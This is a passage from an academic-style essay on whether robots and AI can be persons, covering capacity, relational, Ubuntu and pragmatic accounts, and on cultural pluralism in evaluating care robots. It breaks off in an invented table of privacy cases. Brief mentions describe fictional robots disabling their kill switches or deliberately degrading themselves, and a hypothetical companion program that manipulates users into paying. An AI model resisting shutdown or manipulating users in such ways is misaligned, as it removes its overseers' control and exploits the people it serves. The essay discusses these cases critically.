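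On capacity accounts, a being is a person because of what it can do or feel. Gunkel and Wales, in *Debate*, trace this idea back at least to the sixth century, when Boethius defined a person as "an individual substance of a rational nature". John Locke added self-awareness, defining a person as a thinking being that has reason and reflection and can consider itself as itself. Other philosophers look for sentience, the capacity to feel things like pleasure and pain.

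On relational accounts, a being is a person through its ties to others. On conferral accounts, a community makes a being a person by granting it that status, sometimes for purely practical reasons. A being can have either the ties or the status without the other. For example, a family may love a robot that no court will recognise as a person, while a court can recognise a company as a person even if nobody is attached to it.

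| Account | What makes a being a person | Evidence an evaluator would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Reason, self-awareness or sentience | How it reasons about unfamiliar cases, signs of feeling, and knowledge of how it works inside |
| Relational | Ties to others, and often how well it lives up to them | The history of its relationships, and what the people in them say and do |
| Conferral | A community's grant of the status | Laws, court rulings, and whether people hold it to obligations and respect its claims |

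### Adam and Klara

*The Moral Standing of Social Robots* (Jecker, Atuire and Ajei, 2022) compares two robots, both from novels, about which these accounts disagree.

Adam comes from Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*, set in an alternative 1980s London. Charlie buys him, and Charlie's girlfriend Miranda helps choose his settings. Adam is sentient, brilliant, and able to deduce what morality requires. He takes over Charlie's work trading shares and currencies from home, and the couple come to depend on his earnings. Then he discovers that Miranda once lied under oath to convict the man who had raped her closest friend. The friend had killed herself, and Miranda had seen no other way to get justice for her.

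Adam reports the lie to the authorities, and Miranda goes to prison. He also gives his earnings to charity. The couple had planned to marry, buy a home and adopt Mark, a small boy they had fostered, and Miranda tells Adam that her criminal record will deprive Mark of his one chance of a loving family. Charlie kills Adam with a hammer blow to the head, apparently with a nod from Miranda.

In Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, Klara is the robot companion of Josie, a seriously ill girl. Josie's mother has already lost one child, and a scientist is preparing for Klara to take Josie's place if she dies. Klara comes to believe that this would have failed, because what was special about Josie was not inside her but "inside those who loved her". Jecker and Atuire reject the claim that Klara could be Josie, since a copy is not the same individual as the original, but they accept that Klara could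 be a person, as Josie is. Klara is a loyal friend to Josie, grows close to her mother and her boyfriend, and performs her role well. The manager of the shop that sold Klara could never feel the same about the B3s, a more advanced model.

Jecker and Atuire list what each of three ethical views requires of a person:

| | Ubuntu | Kantian | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communing with others | Required | Not required | Not required |
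| Pro-social virtues, such as loyalty and generosity | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Sentience | Not required | Required | Required |
| Rationality | Required | Required | Not required |
| Deductive moral reasoning | Not required | Required | Not required |
| Is Adam a person? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is Klara a person? | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |

The two Western columns simplify the views they summarize. Sentience alone would make a mouse a person, but utilitarians such as Peter Singer reserve the word for beings that are also rational and self-aware. Jecker and Atuire also mention an interpretation of Kant on which moral reasoning comparable to a human's is enough for personhood, so Klara might qualify too. Adam reasons, feels and has a sense of himself, so he is a person on any of these views.

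### The Ubuntu conception of the person

Ubuntu is a southern African word often translated as "humanness". Philosophers use it for a family of sub-Saharan views expressed in the common saying that a person is a person through other persons. Ifeanyi Menkiti, one of these philosophers, holds that nobody is born with full personhood and that people attain it gradually as a community takes them in, so someone generally becomes more of a person with age.

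Becoming a person is partly a moral process. Kwame Gyekye reports that when the Akan of Ghana say of someone "he is a person", they mean that he has good character, is generous and humble, and respects others. The Yoruba of Nigeria have a phrase meaning "non-person" for a human being who falls short of this. Jecker and Atuire think a robot could progress towards personhood in the same way, as people draw it into their lives. They call such views "African" because many people in the region hold them, not because everyone does.

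Adam fails by this standard because he stands outside the human world and judges it. He shows Miranda no mercy and betrays the people who took him in. Others of his make also fail. One in Vancouver damages its own software to make itself stupid, and eleven disable their kill switches.

The judgement on Adam is less secure than the one on Klara. Charlie and Miranda later agree that they miss him and that he cared for them in his own way, so he had ties of a sort. Many people would also admire a human being who committed his worst offences. A nurse who reports her closest colleague for stealing drugs, and loses every friend on the ward, has damaged the social fabric too. If that makes her less of a person, then on this account honesty reduces personhood wherever a community would prefer silence.

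### Saving Klara or Josie

Jecker and Atuire explore how much a robot could matter by imagining someone who can save either Klara, a robot, or Josie, a human, but not both. They think that people should save the human, other things being equal, and that robots should too. They argue that moral status depends on how well a being can commune with humans in particular, and that all valuing starts from some point of view, which for us is human. They do not argue that humans owe each other special loyalty as members of one family, because robots could then claim an equal right to put robots first.

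They then imagine Klara-Q+, a future robot that relates to Josie better than any human can. Other things being equal, they would still save the human, though they might not if the human were, for example, an unreformable Adolf Hitler. They find a similar preference among American soldiers in Iraq, who gave medals to damaged bomb-disposal robots and held funerals for them, but still sent robots to the bombs in place of people.

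Jecker and Atuire's rule that the human always takes priority when other things are equal is hard to reconcile with their own account. If the ability to relate to humans gives a being its status, Klara-Q+ has more of what matters than any human does. The human point of view explains why relating to humans counts, but not why the being that does it best should come second. Jecker and Atuire also reject a strict hierarchy of humans over other beings, yet their rule is very close to one.

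They also answer the charge that putting humans first is speciesism. They say that people may celebrate what they share as long as they are not cruel to outsiders. They borrow from the philosopher Jeff McMahan the idea that we are tied to other humans by birth. Martians would lack that tie, and so would not have that reason to favour us. But this is close to the appeal to a human family that they have already rejected, because robots from one factory might claim a tie of manufacture.

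### Sentience, authority and the friendless

One objection to the Ubuntu view is that Klara feels nothing, so her compassion is only behaviour. Jecker and Atuire reply that nobody understands even human consciousness well enough to use it as a test. They add that African relational traditions recognise duties to ancestors, who are not sentient, as long as the ancestors stay connected to the community. Another objection is that this kind of personhood is an ideal nobody reaches. They answer that Klara reaches it, and that the Akan say that some people are truly persons.

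They answer the worry that companion robots will replace human company by arguing that firms now design robots for profit but could design them for the good of communities. They also deny personhood to a robot that helps people commit terrible crimes, even if it fits in perfectly with its accomplices.

Gyekye worried that some African accounts give communities too much authority over who counts as a person. Jecker and Atuire welcome this authority in the case of robots, because they think people should be able to switch off a dangerous machine. But they limit it by adopting a view held by the Bulsa, a people of northern Ghana, that anything with a relationship to human beings deserves some respect. On this view, Charlie did wrong when he smashed Adam's head, although Adam was not a person.

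The main objection to relational accounts is that they do not protect a human being whom the community has shut out. Suppose a village accuses a widow of witchcraft and drives her away, and nobody visits her again. If her ties made her a person, her neighbours took away her personhood by cutting them. The friendless man who was a hard case for MacDorman and Cowley's relationship benchmark is in a similar position. Wales, who debates personhood with Gunkel, resists treating it as solely a social achievement because societies easily deny personhood to certain groups.

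Gyekye answers that others still owe certain conduct to a human being who is not a person, because she is human. That would protect the widow from the worst treatment, but her protection would not depend on being a person. Most philosophers want the word "person" to identify who is owed such protection, and in her case it no longer does.

Jecker and Atuire recall that people have used capacity accounts that equate personhood with intellect, rationality and autonomy to exclude women, people who were not white, small children and people with cognitive impairments. Wales prefers the philosopher Robert Spaemann's view that an individual is a person by belonging to a kind whose mature members ordinarily have the relevant capacities. This view includes newborn babies and severely disabled adults without making personhood a matter of human biology, but it is harder to apply to machines. If one robot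 in a production run of a thousand became self-aware, the ordinary members of its kind would still lack self-awareness, and it is unclear whether that robot would count as a person.

### Coeckelbergh on moral standing

Even someone who accepted a list of capacities might be unable to apply it. Coeckelbergh (2013), in *The Moral Standing of Machines*, writes about moral standing, which concerns whether and how a being matters morally and is broader than personhood. He sets out the usual reasoning as an argument:

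1. This entity has a certain property, such as the ability to suffer.
2. Any entity with that property has a certain moral status.
3. Therefore, this entity has that status.

He doubts both premises. Nobody can observe another being's consciousness directly, and nobody has a "Book of Values" that lists which properties matter. The argument also fails to explain how people behave. Older people who use Paro, the robotic seal, may know it is a machine, but they stroke it, talk to it as they would to a baby, and take care not to drop it. Anyone who relies on the argument can only tell them they are confused.

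Coeckelbergh proposes that moral standing grows within relationships. To understand Paro's standing in a care home, an evaluator would ask who uses it, how long it has been there, whether the staff encourage the residents' attachment, and whether people call it "it" or "she". What users learn by living with a robot counts as evidence, even if they cannot put it into words. He warns against turning relationships into a new dogma, since a list of relations would raise the same doubts as the list of properties it replaced. Based on his experience of the robots of his time, he also doubts that people and robots can have the kind of ethical relationship in which questions of category no longer arise.

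Coeckelbergh's approach suits Kahn and colleagues' benchmarks, which measure how robots appear to the people who deal with them. Its weakness is that a being can appear to matter less than it does. Slave owners lived with their slaves every day and had plenty of the concrete experience that Coeckelbergh values. He accepts that some ways of seeing are better than others but offers no general standard for telling which. People who already have a relationship with something also still need to ask what they know about it, though he suggests otherwise. A farmer can keep a cow for ten years without noticing that she is in pain, and her pain still matters.

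### Turner's case against criteria

Turner (2023) argues in *Will We Know Them When We Meet Them?* that any list of criteria for personhood will leave borderline cases that nobody can settle. If surgeons replaced a woman's body with synthetic parts, piece by piece, she would still be a person after getting an artificial arm, but nobody can say how much of her brain they could replace before she stopped being one. Criteria based on mental abilities have the same problem. Other primates show some self-awareness and crows use tools, so a list with low requirements will include many animals, while one that includes algebra will exclude many people.

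Personhood is also hard to test under relational accounts, which treat it as a way of living with others over time, because evaluators have no single ability to measure. An engineer could build a machine that arranges its memories into a life story, but a test that found such a story would show only that the program worked as intended.

Turner draws on the philosopher Chappell, who thinks that we treat someone as a person before we look for the capacities that others use as criteria for personhood. Parents treat a baby as a person from the start, and then look for her growing reason and self-awareness. Turner would likewise treat AI entities as persons by default, until experience persuades us otherwise, much as people who hear a rustle in the garden at night assume that someone is there. He thinks that wrongly denying personhood to a whole group could be catastrophic, and that "there is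 nothing lost" by adopting the default.

The main objection is that giving machines the benefit of the doubt about personhood might do considerable harm. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson worries that people who treat robots as persons will have less attention left for one another. A company could also design a companion program to display pleas against canceling a subscription, and a lonely user who gives it the benefit of the doubt would keep paying. A weaker default, such as not tormenting a machine while its status is in doubt, would carry much less risk and still prevent some of the harm Turner fears.

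The default does not remove the need for criteria either. If experience can persuade us that a machine is not a person, we need some idea of what evidence should persuade us. Turner reports that Chappell concedes beings very unlike humans may require special evidence, and he expects most machines to be borderline cases. He would leave the decision to intuition, but he admits that intuition has led people to deny personhood to groups of human beings.

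### Personhood as a bundle of obligations

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) define personhood as a bundle of obligations that a society confers on something, often to solve a practical problem. The bundle includes what the entity owes others and what others owe it. They reject the search for what a person really is and instead ask which obligations would be useful to assign to which AI systems.

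One of their models is the law of the sea. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so courts can arrest the ship itself, hear a case against it, and sell it to pay the victims, though nobody thinks the ship is conscious. Its personhood consists mainly of liability. Another model is the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017 after more than a century of struggle. The local Māori people regard the river as an ancestor that has made them who they are and to which they owe care in return. The river's personhood consists mainly of claims on others.

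Leibo and colleagues think that societies can take the bundle apart for machines too. Property offers a precedent, since someone may have the right to use land but not to sell it. They imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, a court needs something to hold responsible. Lawmakers could require such agents to register and to keep money in reserve for damages, without giving them a vote or deciding whether they are conscious. The scheme works only if courts can find the agent again, but a program can copy itself and run under a new name. Leibo and colleagues therefore argue that an artificial person must have a stable identity that it cannot discard.

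An agent might instead acquire claims on others through its relationships with them. If an AI has taught a community's children and kept the community's stories for generations, people there may feel obliged to preserve it, and they would probably not delete it even if someone proved that it feels no pain.

Leibo and colleagues, who never list features that would make an AI a person, think scientists should find out what leads communities to treat something as a person. Kahn and colleagues' benchmarks had a similar purpose.

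The main objection is that if a community's decision makes someone a person, the community cannot be mistaken about who is one. Aristotle did not regard women or slaves as persons who could take part in the life of the city. In 1927 five women asked the Supreme Court of Canada whether the word "persons" in the country's founding act included women. The court decided that it did not, and the Privy Council in London overruled it on 18 October 1929. A pure conferral account implies that the Privy Council changed the women's status, though it seems more natural to say that it corrected an error.

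Leibo and colleagues have a partial answer. They interpret "this is a person" as an emphatic political claim that certain obligations should take priority, so a reformer can make the claim before the community agrees. They also point out that demands for reform often themselves appeal to norms. But the reformer must then persuade people that a new arrangement would be more useful, and slavery was very useful to the people in a position to judge. The pragmatic account is convincing for ships and ownerless software, where the only question is how to arrange liability, but much less so for anyone who can suffer from the decision.

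### Moral agents that are not persons

All of these accounts concern who counts as a person, but most tests of machine morality examine conduct. Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, argues that a robot can be a moral agent without being a person. He sets three requirements:

- Autonomy: no person directly controls the robot. Robovie, which relied on a hidden operator, would fail at once.
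- Intentionality: the robot's behaviour is so complex that observers can make sense of it only by attributing to it an intention to do good or harm.
- Responsibility: observers can make sense of its behaviour only by assuming that it has a duty to some other moral agent.

Sullins gives the example of a robot that cares for older people. A human nurse is a moral agent, and he thinks a machine with the same duties would be one too, if it met the first two requirements and its programming were complex enough for it to understand its role in caring for the patient. Its beliefs about its duty only have to be apparent, provided that they guide what it does.

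The logician Selmer Bringsjord objects that robots never do anything of their own free will. His laboratory's robot PERI can hold a globe, which stands for doing right, or drop it, which stands for doing wrong, but its program determines which it does. Adding a random element would make PERI less predictable but no freer. Sullins replies that upbringing, culture and brain chemistry shape human choices in much the same way, so requiring complete freedom might rule out human agents too. He also compares robots to guide dogs. People praise both the trainer and the dog, even though they don't think the dog chose its work.

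If Sullins is right, a test of moral conduct does not need to measure personhood, just as a nursing examination does not need to establish that the candidate is a person.

But Sullins's requirements depend heavily on how a machine appears, which leaves the charge of conformity partly unanswered. A patient might think the lookup table that advises the nursing service is keeping quiet out of consideration. An engineer who has read the table can explain its silence without attributing any intention to it. Sullins says observers should describe a machine at a reasonable level of abstraction, meaning with a suitable amount of detail, but the patient's level and the engineer's both seem reasonable. He also holds that robots meeting all three requirements have moral rights and responsibilities, whether or not they are persons. It is hard to see what those rights would protect in a machine that feels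 nothing and has no real beliefs.

### Conformity under each account

On capacity accounts, the charge that moral tests show conformity rather than personhood is largely correct. Wales compares apparently personal robots to an Imax planetarium. A visitor who did not know where she was would be justified in believing she was looking at the night sky, but she would be wrong. A robot may likewise give us all the evidence that ordinarily justifies believing someone is a friend, without being anyone's friend. Good answers to unfamiliar questions are some evidence that a machine can reason, so Kantians should give them some weight. But they are hardly evidence that it feels anything, so they should count for little with someone who thinks a person must be sentient.

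On the Ubuntu view, conforming to a community's norms is part of how anyone becomes a person. A child becomes a person partly by learning to greet her elders, share her food and keep her word. Kahn and colleagues' ruthless dictator is a less obvious example of a person than they assumed, since he lacks the generosity and respect for others that Gyekye's Akan speakers expect of a person.

A good score on a moral test would still not be enough for personhood, because incorporation into a community takes years and depends on how other people respond. It is also unclear whether the virtues require feelings or motives as well as behaviour. Jecker and Atuire cite a view of robotic carers on which expressive behaviour matters and inner feelings do not. If they accept this view for every virtue, a robot that follows a good enough script could be as much a person as Klara. If loyalty and compassion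 require the right motives, evaluators again have to ask what produces the behaviour.

The robot that fits in with criminals raises the other charge, that evaluators assume moral universals. The robot follows all of its accomplices' norms, but Jecker and Atuire deny that it is a person because it harms others and the wider community. Their judgment requires a standard for what is pro-social that comes from outside the robot's group. An Ubuntu test therefore could not take all its norms from the people around the robot.

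Conformity matters most directly on the pragmatic account. Leibo and colleagues write that a community's recognition of a person is "dependent on adherence to norms". A robot's long record of keeping confidences gives people a reason to trust it with more obligations, and perhaps to accept some obligations to it. But the ship became a legal person without keeping any norms, because people needed something to sue. Passing a test also confers nothing until people act on the result. If a health service registered robots that passed a confidentiality test, and the law let patients claim damages from registered robots, passing would help to make a robot a person for the purpose of paying damages, but would not strengthen its claim to anything else.

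## Pluralist evaluation and the defence of common standards

A health service that registers care robots according to how well they keep confidences must decide whether to use the same test everywhere. Ethical pluralists would let communities interpret a shared norm in their own ways. Defenders of common standards reply that some requirements should be the same for everybody, partly because local norms can be cruel. Since most pluralists exclude some local norms and most defenders of common standards allow some local variation, they disagree largely about how much to require of every robot and who decides.

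### One norm and several interpretations

Ess (2021), in *2021 Summer Issue Special*, looks for a position between monism and relativism. Monists believe that a single set of norms, which they usually take to be their own, is right for everyone. He calls his alternative *pros hen* pluralism, from the Greek for "towards one".

The phrase comes from Aristotle, who noticed that we call people, diets and complexions healthy without meaning quite the same thing each time. A diet is healthy because it produces health and a complexion because it is a sign of health, so the different meanings all refer to health. Ess thinks the practices of different cultures can be related in the same way. Two societies may handle medical secrets differently, yet both may be interpreting a norm of privacy. In *Cybernetic Pluralism in an Emerging Global Information and Computing Ethics*, Ess (2007) argued that Asian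 as well as Western traditions contain this kind of pluralism.

On this view, a robot that tells nobody about Louis's falls and another household's robot that tells only the eldest son could both respect privacy. Evaluators would have to judge whether each practice is a reasonable way to protect people from unwanted exposure.

*Pros hen* pluralism differs from a *modus vivendi*, in which groups tolerate one another's norms without looking for anything that connects them. It also differs from John Rawls's overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles from within different moral outlooks, because it lets people interpret a shared principle in ways that remain far apart. This contrast is less sharp than Ess suggests, since people who interpret a norm differently still share that norm.

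The view grew partly out of problems with computer systems. At a 1998 conference on culture and technology, researchers described how Western designers' preference for open access to information conflicted with the customs of the Ngaluma, Injibandi and Banjima peoples of Australia. Under these customs, only certain people may hold some kinds of knowledge, and nobody should speak the names of the dead. A companion robot that answered a girl's questions about her late grandfather might seem kind in Oslo but cause deep offence in these communities. Ess calls the export of such design choices "computer-mediated colonization".

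No rule determines whether a practice interprets a norm or violates it, so pros hen pluralism relies on *phronesis*, Aristotle's term for practical judgement, which people develop through experience and by studying earlier cases. Relying on judgement is realistic, but it makes results hard to reproduce, because two experienced evaluators may judge the same robot differently. They could reduce the problem by publishing their decisions with reasons, as courts do.

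Choosing the "one" is also difficult. Ess discusses an article by Rockwell Clancy on China's social credit system, which many Western critics see as a threat to privacy and freedom. Clancy argues that Chinese and Western societies both need large numbers of strangers to cooperate. In the West, belief in a watchful god encouraged strangers to trust each other, while China relied more on families and local authorities, and social credit may help to build that trust. Clancy stresses that he is trying to understand the system, not defend it ethically. He is right to be cautious, because a slave plantation is also a form of large-scale cooperation. If the "one" is broad enough, almost any practice will point towards it, so an evaluator must also say which practices would fail.

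### The elephant in the parable

In an Indian parable, several blind men touch an elephant. One feels its leg and says it is like a tree, while another feels its ear and says it is like a fan. Hongladarom (2021), in *Charles Ess's Pros Hen Ethical Pluralism*, uses the parable to ask what the "one" in pros hen pluralism is. He thinks the elephant is the social reality people share at a particular time, including trade, communication and the international agreements that practically every country accepts. This reality is like the value of a Thai banknote, which is real but depends on institutions that people could change. People could not discover it once and for all through reason, in the way Kant might have hoped.

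Hongladarom's main example is privacy in Thailand. Traditionally, more powerful people had more privacy, whereas the liberal view gives everyone the same right to it. He observes that many Thais, including the young people who protested in 2020, now want a more equal society. He concludes that treating privacy as everyone's right has become the norm, though he does not consider Western norms superior.

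He admits that a society whose people firmly supported the old hierarchy might not converge with liberal societies on privacy. Each society would have its own "one", though its members could still hold different views. The two societies might agree only on broader matters, such as that killing and cheating are wrong. An evaluator could then use a single answer key for whether a robot may cheat a patient, but would need two for whether it may tell an employer what his maid said in private.

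Hongladarom's account explains why evaluators may have to revise an answer key when a society changes. But the fact that most societies accept a norm does not show that they should, since slavery was once lawful in much of the world.

Hongladarom says that people who use cultural differences to justify repression don't grasp even part of the truth. Social reality alone can't exclude them, since repressive governments trade with everybody else and belong to the same international bodies. His better argument is that privacy protects people from those who have power over them, so a society that reserves it for the powerful denies it to the people who need it most. This argument depends on the purpose of privacy and would hold even if every country were hierarchical.

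### Roles for robots

*Role-based Morality, Ethical Pluralism, and Morally Capable Robots* (Zhu, Williams and Wen, 2021) applies pros hen pluralism to role ethics, which derives people's obligations from roles such as parent, doctor or friend. The paper compares Western and Confucian versions of role ethics. In both, a role includes expectations about what someone in it ought to do. For example, a father who takes his child to an emergency department may know nothing about the doctor, but he knows what a doctor should do.

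Western and Confucian role ethics differ about where obligations come from. Western role ethicists tend to work them out in advance by reasoning about the role. Confucians hold that people learn what a good daughter or friend does by living in the role with particular people. Confucians also treat family roles as the model for public ones, so they would doubt that a man who neglects his parents could be a loyal employee. Western writers usually treat family and public roles separately.

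Neither tradition has a ready-made set of roles for robots. Confucianism names five basic relationships, including those between parents and children and between husband and wife, but several do not suit a machine and some imply sexist hierarchies. Zhu and colleagues therefore suggest others: owner and owned robot, expert and novice, supervisor and subordinate, teammates, and friends. An evaluator would have to know which of these roles a robot has before judging whether its blunt correction was appropriate.

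Zhu and colleagues recommend combining the two traditions. In their example, Tina buys a companion robot programmed with some general obligations. Over time, it learns her goals and habits, and some of these obligations may change or disappear. Tina also reconsiders her own role towards the robot. An evaluator could test the robot on the general obligations before the sale and assess the relationship a year later.

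The later test would be hard to mark because the same change in behaviour could be an improvement or a fault. If the robot stops reminding Tina to phone her sister, it may have learned that the sister bullies her, or only that Tina complains less when it keeps quiet. Evaluators would also need a list of obligations that the robot must never unlearn, such as not lying to Tina about her medicine, and they could not work out that list from her habits.

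Roles can also make conflicting demands. Zhu and colleagues describe a robot caregiver whose patient refuses her medication. Its role requires it both to improve her wellbeing and to respect her choices. Ess compares such conflicts to the one in Sophocles' *Antigone*, whose heroine must either disobey the king or leave her brother unburied. He connects the play with a Western tradition of conscientious objection, and he wants a more relational ethics to keep the individual's right to disobey.

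Zhu and colleagues accept that roles alone do not give enough guidance. They report Kathleen Higgins's worry that Confucian role ethics may reinforce oppressive roles, for instance at the expense of sexual minorities. They also cite Daniel Bell, who thinks that external standards, such as human rights, must limit what a role can demand. A robot that helps a husband monitor his wife's phone may be an excellent servant by his household's standards. An evaluator needs a standard from outside the household to criticise it, so role-based pluralism still depends on some common standards.

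### Obstacles to a global ethics

In a 2025 article, Coeckelbergh describes three challenges for anyone who wants a global ethics of AI: cultural differences, geopolitics and anthropocentrism.

A common response to cultural differences is that human rights apply to everyone. Coeckelbergh agrees with the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong that this response pays too little attention to culture. People interpret the same rights differently, and cultures that emphasise the community may not consider individual rights especially important. But Coeckelbergh also warns against using cultural difference as an excuse to stop looking for common ground. He favours a continuing dialogue in which people look for common ground, which could include human rights, instead of assuming it.

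He also mentions Martha Nussbaum's capabilities, which are things that people everywhere should be able to do or be, though societies may realise them in different ways. This idea would suit the evaluation of care robots. Evaluators everywhere could ask whether a robot helps an old man live safely and have some say in his own life, and let each community decide how the robot should do so.

Politics may prevent the dialogue. Governments that see AI as an arms race, or that insist on controlling their own data and technology, have little interest in shared norms, and war destroys the trust that dialogue needs. If moral arguments fail, Coeckelbergh suggests arguing, as Thomas Hobbes did for government, that states should accept a few minimal rules because all of them would be worse off without any. Such a contract would not require states to agree about values, but they would have reason to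 include only rules that protect them from one another. They might agree to keep AI away from nuclear weapons but set no rules for how a robot treats a widow in another country.

Coeckelbergh criticises AI ethics for anthropocentrism, the belief that human beings matter most. He objects that the field mostly ignores effects on animals and the environment, although many cultures see people as closely connected to both. The Inuit, for example, see the animals they hunt as spiritual beings who deserve respect. A care robot that protects its owner's privacy but lets his dog starve might still get full marks on a test that has no questions about animals.

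Molotokienė (2026) argues in *Intercultural Artificial Intelligence* that cultures do not agree on common ethical guidelines for AI because their worldviews and values differ, and because no method for settling disputes about values is both reliable and accepted everywhere. If a Buddhist and a liberal disagree about whether there is an individual self for privacy to protect, neither can point to an experiment that the other must accept.

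Both reasons are plausible, but they do not show that common guidelines are impossible, because people can agree on a rule without settling the dispute behind it. The article also reviews existing literature and offers no new evidence about what cultures accept.

Molotokienė ends more optimistically, with a universalism grounded in pluralism, in which people would use practical wisdom to apply the universal principles of justice, accountability, human dignity and respect for life locally. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that there is no accepted way to settle disputes about values, because people will also disagree about whether a particular application of dignity is legitimate. The most consistent interpretation is that cultures can share general principles but not yet the guidelines for applying them.

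### The case for common standards

The UN agency UNESCO adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. The Recommendation aims to provide "a universal framework of values, principles and actions" to guide states' laws and policies (quoted in Ziesche, 2023, *Stimuli from selected non-Western approaches to AI ethics*). Its list of values starts with human rights, fundamental freedoms and human dignity.

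The best argument for a common standard is that it protects people from their own communities. If everyone in a village approves of reading a young woman's letters, a test based on the village's norms will give full marks to a robot that opens them. Human rights give her grounds to object that do not depend on her neighbours' approval.

Ess, though a pluralist, also sees the need to condemn some local norms. He argues that consistent relativists must tolerate everything, including racism and genocide, but a relativist can still condemn a genocide by the norms of her own society. She must also accept, however, that the killers are doing nothing wrong by the norms of theirs, and evaluators need a stronger position than that. If a government wants robots to report which patients belong to a persecuted minority, a robot that refuses should score higher in every country, including that one.

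Common standards also do not require a common philosophy, since a Buddhist and a liberal can accept the same privacy rule for different reasons. Ziesche quotes the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who asks whether there is a fair way to choose principles for AI "in the absence of moral agreement". If there is, a common standard could get its authority from how people chose it, and nobody would have to prove it objectively true.

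Ziesche examined ten concepts from outside mainstream Western AI ethics and judged seven fully compatible with it and three partially compatible. The seven include the Hindu idea of dharma, which requires an action's motive, means and consequences all to be righteous. These results are encouraging, but they are one author's judgements, and he often counted a concept as compatible because it would raise awareness of something that Western lists neglect.

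One of the three, the Buddhist denial of a permanent self whose privacy needs protecting, shows how reconciliation can favour one side. Ziesche suggests that AI systems should protect the privacy of people who want it, while others may be indifferent. This leaves the choice to each individual, as a liberal would already recommend.

Western authors have also written most of the existing guidelines. Ziesche cites a 2020 inventory of 167 sets of guidelines, of which 15 came from Asia and one from Africa. The imbalance is a reason to doubt that these authors considered every serious objection, though it does not show that the guidelines are wrong.

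Some defenders of common standards would give robots a procedure instead of a list of values. Fink, Maresch and Gartner (2023), in *Programmed to do good*, propose building Kant's categorical imperative into social robots. A maxim is a person's own principle of action, and Kant's test is whether one could want everyone to act on it. The robot would go through these steps:

1. It identifies the maxim behind each action open to it.
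2. It simulates whether one would want that maxim to become a general law.
3. It compares the result with the consensus that has emerged from public discussion in the community.
4. It performs the action only if the two agree.

Fink and colleagues reject programs that only add up benefits and harms, because they think usefulness to individuals cannot justify an action morally. Their test rules out some bad conduct, such as a robot promising secrecy so that a patient will confide in it, then selling what he says. If everyone who promised secrecy did this, nobody would confide in anyone, so the robot's maxim could not work as a general law. This reasoning doesn't depend on the customs of Chicago or Bhubaneswar.

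The test helps much less with the cases people actually dispute. One can want a general law that carers keep quiet about falls when the patient asks them to, or one that carers tell the family about every fall. Both may pass the test because neither law undermines itself.

Fink and colleagues leave such choices to public discussion, which the robot would follow through scientific publications and media releases. They accept that maxims will differ between communities and do not propose a specific ethics. The result is a universal procedure with local content, which is close to pros hen pluralism. Their use of media data also fits badly with their starting point, taken from Hume, that nobody can derive what ought to be from data about what is, because what newspapers print is data about what is. This data also probably leaves out Louis's daughters-in-law, who do the extra work when he falls.

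Another objection to common standards is that people will never agree on which ethical theory to program into a machine. *Artificial Moral Agents*, by Reiter, Norman and colleagues, reports Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan's reply that people disagree about human moral decisions too. Health services employ nurses under a professional code that nurses of many faiths can follow, even though philosophers still disagree about ethical theory. But such codes are usually national, so the comparison supports a common standard within a country better than one for the whole world.

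### Tolerance and who speaks for a culture

Ess and others think relativists contradict themselves if they say that no norm is universal and that everyone must therefore tolerate other cultures. Pluralists might contradict themselves in the same way, since they want people, presumably everyone, to respect cultural differences.

Pluralists can admit that tolerance is a universal moral norm, because unlike relativists they never denied that some norms are universal. Their view is then less neutral than it may sound, because a sect that believes it must convert its neighbours has to give up much more for tolerance than a liberal does. Pluralists could instead recommend tolerance as a way to avoid conflict, which would not require a universal moral norm. But a powerful majority with nothing to fear from a small minority would then have no reason to tolerate it.

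It is also unclear whose account of a culture's values evaluators should accept. In the 1990s, politicians such as Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew appealed to "Asian values" when Westerners criticised them over individual rights. *The Asian Values Debate and the Moral Synthesis Goals of Comparative Philosophy* (1997) argues that this appeal combines an excuse with a request for moral respect. The two are hard to combine, because offering an excuse concedes that something needs excusing, and people who ask for respect may claim to have done nothing wrong.

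Suppose a company sells a care robot that reports patients' political opinions, and defends the practice by appealing to local culture. If this is an excuse, the robot should still lose marks. If the company means that the practice is right, it owes people a reason, and evaluators should find out what both the patients and the government think of it.

The term "Asian values" poorly describes what people in Asia value. Ess repeats Clancy's observation that people in China, Hong Kong and Singapore are in important ways more similar to people in Zimbabwe, Israel and Malaysia, respectively, than to one another. People within a single community also disagree, like the Druze wives who thought the restrictions on them were unfair.

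A local majority can hide such a disagreement. Suppose a village of 50 men and 50 women votes on whether a robot may tell a husband whom his wife has phoned. If 45 men and 10 women say yes, the village approves by 55 votes to 45, although 40 of the 50 women object. A local answer key based on this vote would override most of the women's views, much as critics say global standards override the views of whole cultures. Evaluators could avoid this by separately recording the answers of the people whose secrets are at stake.

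### Whether common standards keep their content

People may accept a common standard because they understand its words differently. Coeckelbergh cites Rueda and colleagues, who point out that people have appealed to dignity both to defend and to oppose care robots for older people. If a robot washes an old man, no stranger has to see him naked, but he may feel that it handles him like furniture. Both sides can sign a declaration in favour of dignity and still disagree about the robot.

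Privacy has the same problem. According to Ziesche, China's ethical guidelines for AI resemble Western ones and include respect for privacy, but the Chinese approach differs considerably in practice. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects people from "arbitrary interference" with their privacy. Louis and his family could all accept this and still disagree about whether it would be arbitrary for a robot to report his falls.

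Defenders of human rights can answer that courts regularly interpret vague words. Once a court has ruled that prison officers may not routinely read prisoners' letters to their lawyers, the right to privacy has a definite meaning for the next prisoner. Evaluators could build up a similar record of decisions about robots. Some cases need no ruling, since nobody doubts that a robot may not sell film of a patient in the bath. Common standards are therefore most definite where hardly anyone would object to them, and people need local interpretations mainly in other cases.

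### Two care robots and ten privacy cases

An invented example shows how much the choice of answer key can matter. Three communities, Harbour, Valley and Hill, have each decided whether a care robot should tell someone a piece of information or keep it private. The majority key records the answer that at least two of the three communities give.

| Who asks, and what about | Harbour | Valley | Hill | Majority key | Robot A | Robot B |
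|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A salesman, about the patient's medical records | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep | Tell | Keep |
| 2. A stranger, about when the house will be empty | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep | Tell | Keep |
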